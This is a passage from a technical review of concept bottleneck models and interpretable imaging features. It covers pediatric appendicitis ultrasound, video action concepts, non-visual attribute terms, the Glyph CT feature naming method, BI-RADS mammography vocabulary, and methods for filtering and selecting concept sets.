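The same network encodes each of a child's $V$ images as a vector $h_v$. The model then combines the vectors into one, predicts the nine signs from it, and predicts the diagnosis from the signs. Marcinkevičs and colleagues tried two ways of combining them, both of which accept any number of images. One is the average:

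$$\bar h = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} h_v$$

Averaging dilutes a sign that appears in only one image. If a feature is 1 on the image with the target sign and 0 on all others, its average is 1 for a child with one image and 0.07 for a child with fifteen. The alternative is an LSTM, a network that reads the images in order and updates a running summary, so it can retain information from a single image. The table gives the area under the curve for each sign, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. All three versions learned the signs first and the diagnosis afterwards.

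| Sign | Children with it | Single view | Several views, averaged | Several views, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix visible | 76% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Free fluid in the abdomen | 43% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Changed layers of the appendix | 14% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Target sign | 13% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Reaction in surrounding tissue | 33% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Enlarged, inflamed lymph nodes | 21% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
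| Thickened bowel wall | 8% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Stool blocking the colon | 6% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gas in the intestine | 15% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Mean of the nine | – | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The LSTM version beat the single-view version on every sign, although neither could predict a thickened bowel wall. The averaging version improved much less, and it did worse than the single-view version on the surrounding tissue. The test set has only about 58 children, of whom perhaps eight have stool blocking the colon. With so few cases, the sampling error on the 0.68 is about 0.1, so the ranking for the rarer signs is uncertain.

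The LSTM's largest lead over averaging is for "appendix visible" (0.83 against 0.61), and part of it may come from the number of images rather than what they show. A sonographer who finds the appendix will probably save more pictures of it. An LSTM's output can depend on the number of images, but an average doesn't directly encode it. Training a classifier on only the number of images per child would show how much of the 0.83 this accounts for.

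The visibility of the appendix is itself a concept here, which is unusual and useful, but the other concepts are still yes-or-no. Examiners saw the appendix in 76% of the children and the target sign in 13%, so about 17% of the children with a visible appendix had the sign. In the other 24% of children, examiners could not tell whether the sign was present, and the data presumably record it as absent.

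The diagnosis may depend on visibility too. For children who had no operation, the label was "appendicitis" only if the appendix measured at least 6 mm and a clinical score was high enough. Of the 383 appendicitis labels, 151 came from this rule. An examiner can't measure an appendix that isn't in view, so some children may have the label "no appendicitis" because nobody found the appendix. That could be one reason its visibility is such an important concept for the diagnosis.

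Marcinkevičs and colleagues also addressed concepts missing from the list. They added a second branch to the model that learns extra features from the images, and the classifier uses these alongside the nine signs. During training, another network is trained to predict the signs from the extra features, and the model is penalised when those predictions are accurate. This pushes the features towards information that the signs don't contain. The area under the curve for the diagnosis was 0.64 with a single view, 0.73 with the LSTM and 0.80 with the extra features. The extra features don't help to predict the signs, though, and they have no names, so a doctor can't check or correct them.

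Another weakness of the LSTM version is that its diagnoses changed with the order of the images. Using several views instead of one also did not improve predictions of whether a child would have surgery. A 2026 review, *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language Models*, counts interpretable ultrasound models among the best machine learning work on childhood appendicitis, but still finds a wide gap between reported performance and readiness for the clinic.

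### Labels for the image, the examination and the patient

If a dataset stores only one yes-or-no value per child, nobody can later tell which image showed the sign, or whether any image could have shown it. Researchers should keep separate records at three levels.

| Level | Labels | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Which view it is; for each concept, present, absent or not visible | The concept score and a separate visibility score |
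| Examination | For each concept, present, absent or undetermined, with the images that support the answer | The combined score and the number of images behind it |
| Patient | The diagnosis and how doctors reached it; changes between dates | The final prediction, with each patient counted once |

Software can often identify the type of view. In *Detecting Heart Disease from Multi-View Ultrasound Images* (2023), a classifier sorted heart ultrasound images into two standard views and "other" with a balanced accuracy of 97% to 98%. A similar classifier for the abdomen could at least flag images whose view can't show the target sign.

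When image labels are combined into an examination label, one image showing the concept is enough for "present", but the evidence needed for "absent" depends on the concept. For the target sign, a few clear cross-sections of the appendix may be enough. Free fluid can collect in several places, so labeling it "absent" requires images of all of them. Without those images, the label should be "undetermined". Some concepts, such as breast asymmetry, can be judged only by comparing images, so they shouldn't have image labels.

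In training, a visibility label $v$ can remove hidden concepts from the loss:

$$-\sum_{i,k} v_{ik}\bigl[c_{ik}\log \hat c_{ik} + (1-c_{ik})\log(1-\hat c_{ik})\bigr]$$

where $c_{ik}$ is the label of concept $k$ in image $i$, $\hat c_{ik}$ is the predicted score, and $v_{ik}$ is 1 if the concept is visible and 0 if not. Saralajew and colleagues used a softer version for the birds, with weights from 1 for a definite answer down to 0.1 for "not visible". Even with a weight of 0, the network still outputs some number for a hidden belly, probably a guess based on the species. That is why the table includes a visibility score, so that a reader knows when to disregard the number next to it.

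All images of one patient should be in either the training data or the test data, not both, because the model may otherwise recognise the patient. Counting every image equally also gives a child with 15 images 15 times the weight of a child with one.

### Movements in clips, objects in whole videos

Some concepts need a sequence of images, even when every part is visible in one. A single frame of a person holding a barbell, for example, can't show whether they are lifting or lowering it. *Pediatric Appendicitis Detection from Ultrasound Images* (2025) recommends that future models analyse full ultrasound videos instead of isolated frames, to capture motion and probe handling. In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built DANCE, a bottleneck for everyday videos that separates movements from objects and scenes.

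DANCE defines its movement concepts without words. Software picks out key moments in each training video and cuts a short clip around each one. A second program finds the positions of the person's joints in every frame of the clip. The researchers then group similar sequences of positions, and each group becomes a concept, which users see as a moving stick figure. A video counts as having a concept if at least one of its clips belongs to that group.

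DANCE's object and scene concepts are words. GPT-4o lists the objects and places that commonly go with each action, and a vision-language model compares each word with a single vector for the whole video. One frame would usually be enough to confirm an object, but DANCE doesn't link objects to frames.

The movement concepts seem to work well. When people rated how well a concept matched the clips that activated it most, the stick figures averaged 4.3 out of 5, terms written by experts 3.4 and GPT-4o's descriptions of movements 2.3. On four datasets, accuracy ranged from 1.4 points above the same network without concepts to 2.8 points below it. When Lee and colleagues played a video of a bow backwards, the prediction changed to a burpee, and the explanation included a movement like standing up. That is only one example, and reversing every test video would be more convincing.

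Poor visibility can also make labels wrong. Lee and colleagues discard clips in which the software detects the joints with low confidence. If someone stands behind a table, the video's clips may be discarded and the video labeled as lacking movements that took place. Recording the number of usable clips with each label would reveal such cases.

The object words may also depend on the action, as the bird attributes depend on the species. GPT-4o selected them because they go with the action, and a vector for a whole baseball video may well be close to "baseball bat" even if no bat ever appears. Scoring each frame separately and storing the highest score with its frame number would let a person check that frame for the bat.

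## Terms from another kind of data

Concept lists for ordinary photographs contain many out-of-modality terms, such as "sweet" for a fruit, just as the mammography list contains findings from ultrasound and MRI. Checking every frame of a video can settle whether a baseball bat appears in it, but not whether a fruit tastes sweet. The opposite mismatch also occurs when a network responds to something in its images that the list has no term for.

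### Timid animals and warm fruits

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning*, collected LAD, a dataset of 78,017 pictures of 230 kinds of animals, fruits, vehicles, electronics and hairstyles. It is meant for zero-shot learning, in which a model uses a list of attributes to recognise classes that were not in its training data. The attributes have to describe the class but need not be visible in a picture, so they took facts about diets, habits and medicinal properties from Wikipedia. LAD has 359 attributes, labelled for 20 pictures per class.

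In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used LAD to train a bottleneck model that classified 97.9% of the pictures correctly. They also ranked the attributes by how much their labels reveal about the class, minus what they share with attributes already chosen. "Tastes sweet" came fifth, "is expensive" seventh, "is timid" 92nd, "is warm or hot" 95th and "eats seeds" 110th.

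The concept "is warm or hot" describes a medicinal property of fruits, presumably from traditional Chinese medicine, which classes foods as warming or cooling. Anyone who sees the phrase in an explanation without that context will think it means temperature, and a dissector would probably match it with pictures of steam. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous concepts can limit accuracy and trust.

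The ranking can't penalise a term for being invisible, because it uses only the labels. If every picture of a class has the same label $c$ for a term, the class $y$ determines the label, and the information they share is simply the entropy of the label:

$$I(c; y) = H(c) - H(c \mid y) = H(c)$$

"Is timid" has a value of 0.323, which is what any yes-or-no label true of about 10% of the pictures would get. "Tastes sweet" has 0.545. A label true of every fruit and nothing else would get about 0.52, because fruits make up 50 of the 230 classes. So "tastes sweet" is probably little more than a label for fruit.

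An image model can score these terms by recognising the class, the shortcut that bottleneck models seem to take with hidden parts of birds. For a network that recognises classes, the best score for term $k$ is

$$\hat c_k(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, c_{yk}$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that picture $x$ shows class $y$, and $c_{yk}$ is the label of that class. Suppose a blurred picture has a 70% chance of showing a bird that eats seeds and a 30% chance of showing one that doesn't. The score for "eats seeds" is then 0.7, but the uncertainty is about which bird it is, since the labels already fix the diet of both. A person who wants to correct the score has to recognise the bird and recall its diet, and could just as well enter the bird's name.

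A bird's appearance can also provide more direct evidence of its diet. Many seed-eating birds have short, thick beaks, so a network might guess the diet of an unfamiliar species fairly well from its beak.

Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier for each attribute, and 28 attributes, including "eats meat", "is nocturnal" and "is quiet", scored below 50% accuracy. They say most of these can't be predicted from sight. That can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time. The training and test pictures also showed the same classes, and an ordinary network classified 85% of the test pictures correctly, so most of the attributes could have been looked up from the predicted class. The low scores more likely come from poor classifiers than from a lack of information in the pictures.

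### Sweetness without tasting

Image models can predict properties that pictures don't show surprisingly well. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, tested 278 properties of 1,854 kinds of objects, using GPT-4o to label which objects had each property. For each property, they trained a linear classifier on a model's vectors for the objects and measured how far its F1 score exceeded that of guessing. Swin-V2, trained only on pictures, scored 47.0 points, close to the 49.8 of the language model Gemma. An untrained image network scored 15.4. Taste was one of the easiest types of property to predict.

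Oneata and colleagues point out a likely reason. Both taste properties, "tastes good" and "tastes sweet", apply only to foods, and foods are easy to recognise. Suppose that 20 of 100 objects are foods and 14 of those are sweet. A classifier that labels every food "sweet" has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82, although it doesn't distinguish sweet foods from sour ones. Testing it on foods alone would show this.

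All the models, including the language models, did better on properties that mostly belong to one broad category, such as food or animals. For the trained models, this correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.59. Category membership therefore seems to explain part of their success, but probably not all of it.

Some visible cues might help even among foods. *FoodSense* (2026), a benchmark for predicting taste, smell, texture and sound from pictures, cites research in which people associate red, pink and rounded shapes with sweetness, and green, yellow and angular shapes with sourness. A model that had learned these associations might beat chance on foods alone, but it could also rate a red chilli as sweet. Its score would only estimate what is usual for similar pictures, as a score for "stable" from a single X-ray does.

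### Loud music and bounding boxes

Researchers disagree about whether such terms belong in a concept set. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, want to exclude them. They object to "loud music" and "location", which the earlier bottleneck model LF-CBM used, because non-visual concepts make that model's concept predictions less faithful to the image. For their own model, they keep a term only if an object detector draws a box around it, with confidence above a threshold, in at least one picture of its class.

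A single box is a low requirement. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class. If the detector wrongly found "loud music" in one picture in 1,000, the term would have a 73% chance of staying in the list. The detector might also draw a box around a loudspeaker, even though a photograph contains no sound. Requiring boxes in a minimum share of the class's pictures would make the filter stricter.

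Tapli and colleagues consider visual grounding "inherently limited in scope", because it misses contextual cues and abstract or relational concepts that are often critical for understanding. They prefer to let experts define the list for each task, such as a hematologist who defines features of the shape and structure of blood cells. Those features are visible under a microscope, so the example supports expert lists but not terms for things that can't be seen. The lists they call relevant for two of their photograph collections come from LF-CBM, so those lists may well include terms like "loud music".

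Part of the disagreement is about what counts as non-visual. A photograph can show that one person is taller than another or that a room is ready for a party, but an object detector might wrongly exclude these terms because they don't fit neatly into a bounding box. The price of a car or the taste of a fruit, however, isn't in the photograph.

Higher classification accuracy isn't enough to show that a model's terms are better. With an average of five terms per class, VLG-CBM reached 73.2% on ImageNet, compared with 60.3% for LF-CBM. But VLG-CBM also did well with random words in De Santis and colleagues' test, so the gain may not come from better terms. On the bird photographs, even an untrained concept layer reached 68.9%, compared with 53.5% for LF-CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM.

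The evidence needed to settle the question depends on what the concept scores are for. If people are supposed to check or correct the scores, the test is whether they agree about a term when they see the picture without the class name. "Taller than" would probably pass, and "eats seeds" would usually fail.

If the model has to recognise new classes, the term's scores must also be tested on classes that were absent from training. Zhao and colleagues divided their classes into five groups for this purpose, and the best of seven methods recognised 54% of pictures from unseen classes. Repeating the experiment with only the visible attributes would show how much the others contribute.

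If the score is only an input to a prediction, such as a patient's risk of disease, accuracy on new patients may be enough. In that case, nobody should present the score as something the image shows.

### How Glyph finds and names features

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by finding the features first and looking for words to describe them afterwards. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with 20,391 abdominal CT scans from 14,652 patients, along with their radiology reports and laboratory results. Merlin, a network trained on CT scans paired with reports and diagnosis codes, turns each scan into 2,048 numbers. A sparse autoencoder then describes those numbers using a dictionary of 8,192 features, keeping only the 40 highest-scoring features for each scan. It is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from those 40. This limit encourages each feature to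 represent one distinct thing.

The scans produced 343 features that were in use, the reports 3,315 and the laboratory results 627. Holland and colleagues kept those that predicted at least one of 141 diagnoses one to four years later, after a strict correction for the 604,185 combinations of feature and diagnosis they tested. They named only the 397 features that remained.

A feature can predict a disease that the scan doesn't show. None of the imaging features captured the progression of kidney disease, which fits the weak link between a kidney's appearance and its function. But a feature for calcium in the aorta predicted 10 of 13 later kidney diagnoses. If a concept set contained "impaired kidney function", a naming method might well give the feature that label. The label would be useful for prediction, but it would misdescribe what the image shows.

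Glyph names an imaging feature using a language model that receives reports but not the scans. The model gets the reports for 20 scans that strongly activate the feature and 20 that activate it weakly or not at all, and writes a sentence about what distinguishes the first group.

The name is then tested on patients whose data weren't used to write it. The language model receives the name and 40 of these patients' reports in mixed order, half of them from scans that strongly activate the feature, and has to identify that half. A feature counts as interpretable if at least 75% of the answers (30 of 40) are right. Random guessing would reach this only once or twice in a thousand attempts. A name with a true accuracy of 70% would pass about 31% of the time, so results near the threshold are less certain.

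Names that are too broad may also pass the test, because it compares strong activation only with little or none. For example, "serious abdominal illness" might pass as the name of a feature that responds to only one such illness. Holland and colleagues suggest adding clinically similar patients whose scans don't activate the feature, which would make this mistake easier to detect.

By this test, the reports could explain 52.5% of the imaging features, compared with 88.6% of the features found in the reports themselves. The report features have an advantage because they are named from the same text they were found in. An imaging feature can be named only if radiologists wrote about the finding, and Glyph uses only the findings section of each report. The 52.5% figure covers only imaging features that predicted disease, so the share for all 343 could be different.

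### Distended bowel loops and a feature without a name

Imaging feature 76 failed the naming test, but it predicted later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, so radiologists looked at scans that activated it and recognised severely distended, fluid-filled bowel loops. Radiologists have words for this finding, but the reports didn't consistently include it. Because this check measured only recall, radiologists still need to test the new description by sorting a mixed set of scans.

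Feature 87 is harder to explain. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 93 of those associations also held at a second hospital. Patients with this feature had often had their gallbladder removed, and some had signs of liver disease, but neither fully explained the associations. To locate the feature, the researchers masked 36 mm cubes in 15 scans and measured how much its activation fell. The most important areas were the veins leading to the liver and from the spleen, the spleen and liver themselves, and the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine.

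Holland and colleagues suggest that Merlin may have learned an imaging pattern that medicine hasn't recognised. The feature could also be a mixture of familiar findings, since liver disease can affect several of these organs at once. They acknowledge that some features combine distinct findings, and that the cause could be Merlin, the autoencoder or findings that often occur together. Comparing the masked scans one by one might help distinguish a single pattern from a mixture. A single pattern should depend on roughly the same areas in every patient, whereas a mixture might depend on the spleen in one patient and the duodenum in another.

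Holland and colleagues also state that nearly half of the imaging features that predicted disease were not consistently documented in the reports. The naming test doesn't quite establish this, because a name can fail for other reasons. The problem may be in the feature, the vocabulary or the source of the words, and each possibility needs its own test.

| Possible fault | Test | Result that points to this fault |
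|---|---|---|
| The feature mixes unrelated findings | Show experts example scans without a name, then ask them to sort new scans | They can't sort the new scans reliably |
| The source of the words omits the finding | Ask experts to name the feature from the scans, then test that name on new scans | The new name works, although the one from the reports failed |
| The vocabulary has no suitable term | Ask experts who can sort the scans to name what they see | They sort the scans correctly but have no term for the pattern |

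For feature 76, the problem is probably in the reports. For feature 87, the sorting test would help to decide between a mixed feature and a missing term. Experts might also fail the test because the pattern is real but too faint for them to see, so the researchers should train the autoencoder again on other patients and check whether the feature returns. A feature that returns could still be a mixture of findings that usually occur together.

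A missing term is easier to detect with a fixed list. A researcher can add a candidate term and rerun the naming method, as Bouanani and colleagues did with their generated labels. If no suitable word exists, a set of example scans can define the concept, much as moving stick figures define movements in DANCE.

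## Building and checking a concept set

Example scans can define a concept that has no name, but most concept sets consist of existing words, and the main task is to find out what each word requires. Much of this work has already been done for mammography in BI-RADS, the vocabulary maintained by the American College of Radiology (ACR), which defines many of its terms by the views on which a finding must appear and the images a reader must compare it with.

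### Asymmetry by views and dates

A screening examination normally consists of four mammograms, two views of each breast. An asymmetry is an area of glandular tissue in one breast that doesn't meet the definition of a mass. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists three kinds. The 2013 edition also had "developing asymmetry", which *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) describes as a focal asymmetry that is new, or that is larger or more conspicuous than on earlier images. The last column of the table follows from the definitions.

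| Term | Definition | Fewest images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Visible on only one view | Two: one that shows it and one that doesn't |
| Focal asymmetry | Visible on more than one view, smaller than a quadrant, judged against the same place in the other breast | Three |
| Global asymmetry | At least a quadrant, judged against the other breast | Two |
| Developing asymmetry (2013 only) | A focal asymmetry that is new or has grown | Four, from two dates |

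A reader can't verify any of these terms from a single mammogram image. Even to call a finding a plain asymmetry, the reader has to check that it is absent from the second view. If it is present, it is a focal asymmetry or a mass.

The 2025 edition dropped "developing asymmetry" because no other term in the vocabulary includes change over time. Radiologists must still treat a new focal asymmetry as suspicious, but they now record the finding and the change separately. A concept set can likewise have one entry for the finding and another for the comparison between dates.

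The evidence a term requires can also depend on the type of data. The term "mass" used to require two views, but the 2025 edition accepts one if the image comes from tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices. "Milk of calcium" is now called "layering", which describes an appearance instead of a substance. A single picture still cannot show the most important sign of layering, which is that the calcifications change shape between views.

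Readers can disagree even when definitions are clear. *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The readers used the low-energy images from contrast-enhanced mammography, which are similar to ordinary mammograms.

| Judgment | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | 0.820 |
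| Type of lesion | 0.654 |
| Breast density category | 0.569 |
| Architectural distortion | 0.496 |

An earlier study found a kappa of only 0.28 for architectural distortion. *Calidad de las imágenes, la lectura y el servicio de mamografía*, a study of imaging centres in Manizales, Colombia, reports kappas of 0.097 and 0.179 at two centres for whether an asymmetry was present at all. For a third centre, it reports −0.21, with disagreement on 5.4% of cases. If two readers gave yes-or-no answers, −0.21 and 5.4% can't both be right, because kappa can't fall below about −0.03 when readers disagree so rarely. The true kappa may be −0.021. Even then, the readers would have agreed no better than chance, since almost all of their agreement was on cases without an asymmetry.

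Annotators sometimes disagree about where to draw a line. In *Inter-observer agreement according to three methods of evaluating mammographic density*, two readers used the older BI-RADS density categories for 384 women. One reader put 40% of the women in the two densest categories, and the other put 28% there. The two groups overlapped in 28% of the women, so the first reader also counted as dense nearly everyone the stricter reader did. A concept set can handle this kind of disagreement by storing the four categories instead of a yes-or-no label for "dense".

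Kaplan and Aydemir consider it unproven that the 2025 changes make readers more consistent, since most of the available data predate them.

### Filters with fixed thresholds

No comparable vocabulary exists for most photographs, so many developers have a language model write the list and then clean it automatically. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced five filters that others still copy. The paper describes LF-CBM, the model whose list contained "loud music". GPT-3 wrote the terms, and the filters then shortened the list. The table shows what each filter removed for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

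| Filter | Rule for deletion | Terms left, from 177 | Examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Over 30 characters | 174 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Class names | Text similarity above 0.85 to a class | 164 | "a cat", "vehicle", "animal" |
| Duplicates | Text similarity above 0.9 to a term already kept | 154 | "4 wheels", "the ocean", "a strong engine" |
| Presence | Mean CLIP similarity to the five best images below 0.25 | 147 | "a mechanic", "legs", "long legs" |
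| Learnability | Trained concept score matches CLIP's by less than 0.45 | 142 | "a bed", "a wheel" |

The cutoff for presence differs between datasets, from 0.25 to 0.28. The developers chose most of the thresholds by trial and error.

The duplicate filter works well on pairs like "4 wheels" and "four wheels". But it also treated narrower terms as synonyms, deleting "a strong engine" because the list had "an engine" and "large, bulging eyes" because it had "large eyes". The presence filter removed "legs" from a list for pictures that include horses, deer and dogs, so its results seem to reflect CLIP's difficulty with tiny images more than the content of the pictures.

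Accuracy does not reveal such mistakes. The CIFAR-10 model was 86.3% accurate with all the filters and 86.6% accurate with none, but the explanations differed. Without filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car".

In a list of mammography concepts, the length filter would delete "diffusely scattered punctate calcification" and keep "extremely". None of the filters checks how many views or dates a term needs. The presence filter might remove some out-of-modality terms, but "peri-implant fluid" could easily pass because of its keyword. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on their method for specialised medical data if labelled concepts are available.

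Later papers change the details. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) keeps the filters for length, class names and presence. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares each term only with its 64 nearest neighbours, since a list of 20,000 terms has about 200 million pairs. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) keeps the 0.9 threshold for duplicates but deletes every term that contains a class name. For a classifier with a class called "mass", that rule would delete "calcifications in a mass", which is a good description of a finding.

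### Selection by usefulness

Other methods choose the most useful terms instead of deleting bad ones. In LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, introduced, GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class. Another language model splits them into shorter candidate terms, and a greedy search picks up to 50 terms per class. For class $y$ with candidates $S_y$, the search looks for the selection $C_y$ with the highest value of

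$$\alpha \sum_{c \in C_y} D(c) \;+\; \beta \sum_{s \in S_y} \max_{c \in C_y} \phi(s, c)$$

The first part rewards terms that separate the classes. $D(c)$ is the negative entropy of a term's association with the classes, so it is highest (close to zero) for a term that fits only one class. The second part rewards coverage by adding up the similarity $\phi$ between each candidate and the selected term closest to it in meaning.

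An exact copy of a selected term adds nothing to the second part, but it adds the full $D(c)$ to the first part again. If the copy has a $D$ of −1 and a new term has −3, the copy scores higher unless the new term improves coverage by more than $2\alpha/\beta$. Yang and colleagues tune $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on held-out data, so the treatment of duplicates depends on what helps the classifier. The formula also works on one class at a time, so it doesn't prevent two classes from contributing the same concept in different words.

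Selecting terms by this formula doesn't remove invisible properties either. One of the top three terms for the arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", and one for a type of skin lesion is "generally not painful". Human raters found 4.8% of the selected terms non-visual, compared with 5.6% when the search chose candidates at random. For each term, they also marked which of the ten images CLIP ranked highest were described by the term. Averaged over 11 datasets, they accepted 14.1% of these images for the selected terms and 22.5% for the random ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the formula tends to select specific terms that CLIP recognises less reliably. Classification accuracy was slightly higher with the selected terms, however.

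The Matryoshka ranking that Chen and colleagues published in May 2026 uses labels instead of text. At each step, it adds the term $c$ with the highest value of

$$I(c; y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} I(c; s)$$

where $I$ is the information that two sets of labels share, $y$ is the class, and $S$ is the set of terms already chosen. The developers' example is a robin. Once "has red breast" is in the set, "has red chest" adds little, so the method should prefer something like the shape of the beak.

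The redundancy penalty works best early in the selection, because the formula averages redundancy over all the chosen terms, and the penalty for one exact copy shrinks as the set grows. Suppose a term has a relevance of 0.69, about the highest in the ranking for the bird photographs, and shares 0.02 with each unrelated term. An exact copy of it scores 0 when the original is the only term in the set, 0.60 when the set also contains nine unrelated terms, and 0.66 when it also contains 99. Since the twentieth term in the actual bird ranking scores 0.58, an exact copy of the top term would probably appear among the first twenty of 112.

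Two of the published rankings show other problems. In the LAD ranking, "is made of metal" appears both second and third. The two entries share so little information that they can't have the same labels. They probably describe metal in different kinds of object, such as vehicles and electronics, but a reader who sees "is made of metal" in an explanation can't tell which entry is meant. These terms need to be renamed rather than merged.

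The other ranking covers CelebA, a collection of faces labelled with 40 attributes. The model has to predict "Attractive" from the other attributes, yet "Attractive" is first in the list of concepts. "5 o'clock shadow" is second, with a score of 0.0000. The formula gives this score if the target is already in the set, because every remaining term then shares exactly as much with the set as with the target. All the remaining terms therefore score zero, and their order is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on CelebA after a person corrects three concepts. If the model used this ranking, the first correction gave it the correct label. A filter for class names would have prevented this error.

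| Method | Overlapping terms | Context-dependent terms | Out-of-modality terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free filters | Removes close rewordings, and some narrower terms | No check | Removes some, if CLIP matches them poorly |
| LaBo | Discourages them within a class | No check | No check |
| Matryoshka | Penalises shared labels, less and less as the set grows | No check | No check |

Newer methods also don't check whether the evidence for a concept is correct. *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, leaves this to future work. It selects its concepts from features that an unsupervised method found in the network, rather than from a fixed list, and needs far fewer concepts than earlier methods for similar accuracy.

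### Repairing twelve mammography terms

The list below is drawn from terms that Salahuddin and colleagues used or discussed. The repair assumes a network that receives one mammogram at a time. Its first step is to record what each term requires.

| Term | Views | Dates | Type of data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | One, though readers normally use two | One | Mammogram | Use as a heading, "breast density" |
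| densities | Same as "density" | One | Mammogram | Merge with "density" |
| extremely | – | – | – | Drop |
| extremely dense | One, though readers normally use two | One | Mammogram | Score |
| amorphous | One | One | Mammogram | Merge with "amorphous calcification" |
| amorphous calcification | One | One | Mammogram | Score |
| stable calcification | At least one per date | Two | Mammogram | Set aside |
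| asymmetry | Two | One | Mammogram | Set aside |
| saline | Unclear | One | Disputed | Rename "saline implant" and set aside |
| peri-implant fluid | – | One | Ultrasound or MRI | Use as a negative control |
| skin calcification | One | One | Mammogram | Score |
| architectural distortion | One, perhaps two | One | Mammogram | Score |

Whether to merge "density" and "densities" depends on the reports they come from. According to Kaplan and Aydemir, the fourth edition of BI-RADS replaced "density" with "asymmetry" as the name of a finding, so "a density" in an older report may mean a suspicious patch rather than a property of the whole breast. Someone should read each word in its original sentence before merging it. "Amorphous" is safer because the current form uses it only for calcifications.

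After a merge, the researcher should rerun the method with the one remaining phrase. Adding up the old matches isn't enough, because a unit that matched "amorphous" may not match "amorphous calcification".

The next step is to link broad and narrow terms. "Amorphous calcification" and "skin calcification" are both kinds of calcification, but the list lacks the broad term, so the researcher should add it as their parent. A study can then report that a network responds to calcifications without claiming that it distinguishes their shapes. To choose between the parent and child terms when labelling a unit, the researcher needs a metric, such as correlation, that penalises both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow.

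"Extremely" is a fragment of "extremely dense" and describes nothing in an image by itself. "Saline" is also a fragment, but it refers to a real implant filling. Salahuddin and colleagues class it as an ultrasound or MRI term, whereas the ACR form lists saline and silicone implants under mammography. Both could be right if radiologists learn the filling from the patient's records rather than the image. Showing radiologists mammograms of both kinds of implant without the records would test this.

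Architectural distortion stays in the list despite poor agreement between readers. Its definition requires that no definite mass be visible, and ruling out a mass may take a second view, so the labels should record how many views the readers had.

The last step is to check the probe images. Five terms remain for scoring: "calcification", its two subtypes, "extremely dense" and "architectural distortion". Each needs images that show it and images that don't. "Breast density" can only be a heading because every breast has some density. A narrower term also needs images that show its parent term but not the narrower one. If all the calcifications in the collection are amorphous, "calcification" and its amorphous subtype apply to the same images, and no result can distinguish them.

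Even a large collection may contain too few cases of a rare finding. *Mammographic Breast Asymmetry* reports asymmetries in about 3% of mammographic examinations. The test set in the mammography study has 4,095 images, or roughly 1,024 examinations, so about 31 would show an asymmetry of any kind. Developing asymmetries occur in about 1.6 per 1,000 examinations, so the test set would contain one or two.

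The terms set aside can be added back if the network's inputs change. The concept set could include "asymmetry" for a network that takes all four views, and "stable" for one that also takes an earlier examination.

### Impossible terms as negative controls

Testing for "peri-implant fluid" can show how often the method finds something that isn't there, although it can't show what a network has learned from mammograms. Medical laboratories do a similar check when they run a test on a sample known to be free of the disease.

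A good control must be certainly absent from the images. "Stable calcification" is a poor choice because some calcifications in the images are stable, and "saline" is a poor choice as long as its status is disputed. "Peri-implant fluid", "radial folds" and "subcapsular line" are better. "Peri-implant fluid" shares a keyword with terms for visible implants, so it can reveal keyword matching. The other two mostly reveal random matches.

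Controls must be in the same concept set as the real terms, because otherwise the method could never choose them as labels. In CLIP-Dissect, though, each added term lowers the probabilities of the others and shifts the mean score. The researcher should therefore run the method twice, first with controls to measure false matches and then without them to get the results, and apply the threshold from the second run to both.

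The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group of terms | Terms | Matched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored terms | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Terms set aside for lack of views or dates | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Controls that share a keyword with a scored term | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Other controls | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The overall false-match rate is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%, but the rate differs greatly between the two kinds of control. For one kind, the method seems to match keywords nearly half the time.

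A false-match rate also helps to interpret the 60%. Suppose that the method matches every concept the network has learned, and matches the others at the false-match rate $f$. If $m$ is the share of scored terms that matched, the share that the network has really learned is

$$t = \frac{m - f}{1 - f}$$

If $f$ is 10%, $t$ is 56%, but if $f$ is 45%, $t$ falls to 27%. The 27% estimate is more realistic if most scored terms share keywords with one another, as the 79 calcification terms in the mammography study do. In that study, 65% of the mammography terms and 15% of the everyday words matched, which would make $t$ 59%. That is probably too high, because few everyday words resemble a mammography term, which makes them easy controls.

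A handful of controls isn't enough. If the true false-match rate is 20%, five independent controls will produce no false matches about a third of the time, compared with about 1% for twenty. Even twenty controls give an imprecise estimate. If 9 of them match, the 95% interval for the false-match rate runs from about 26% to 66%.

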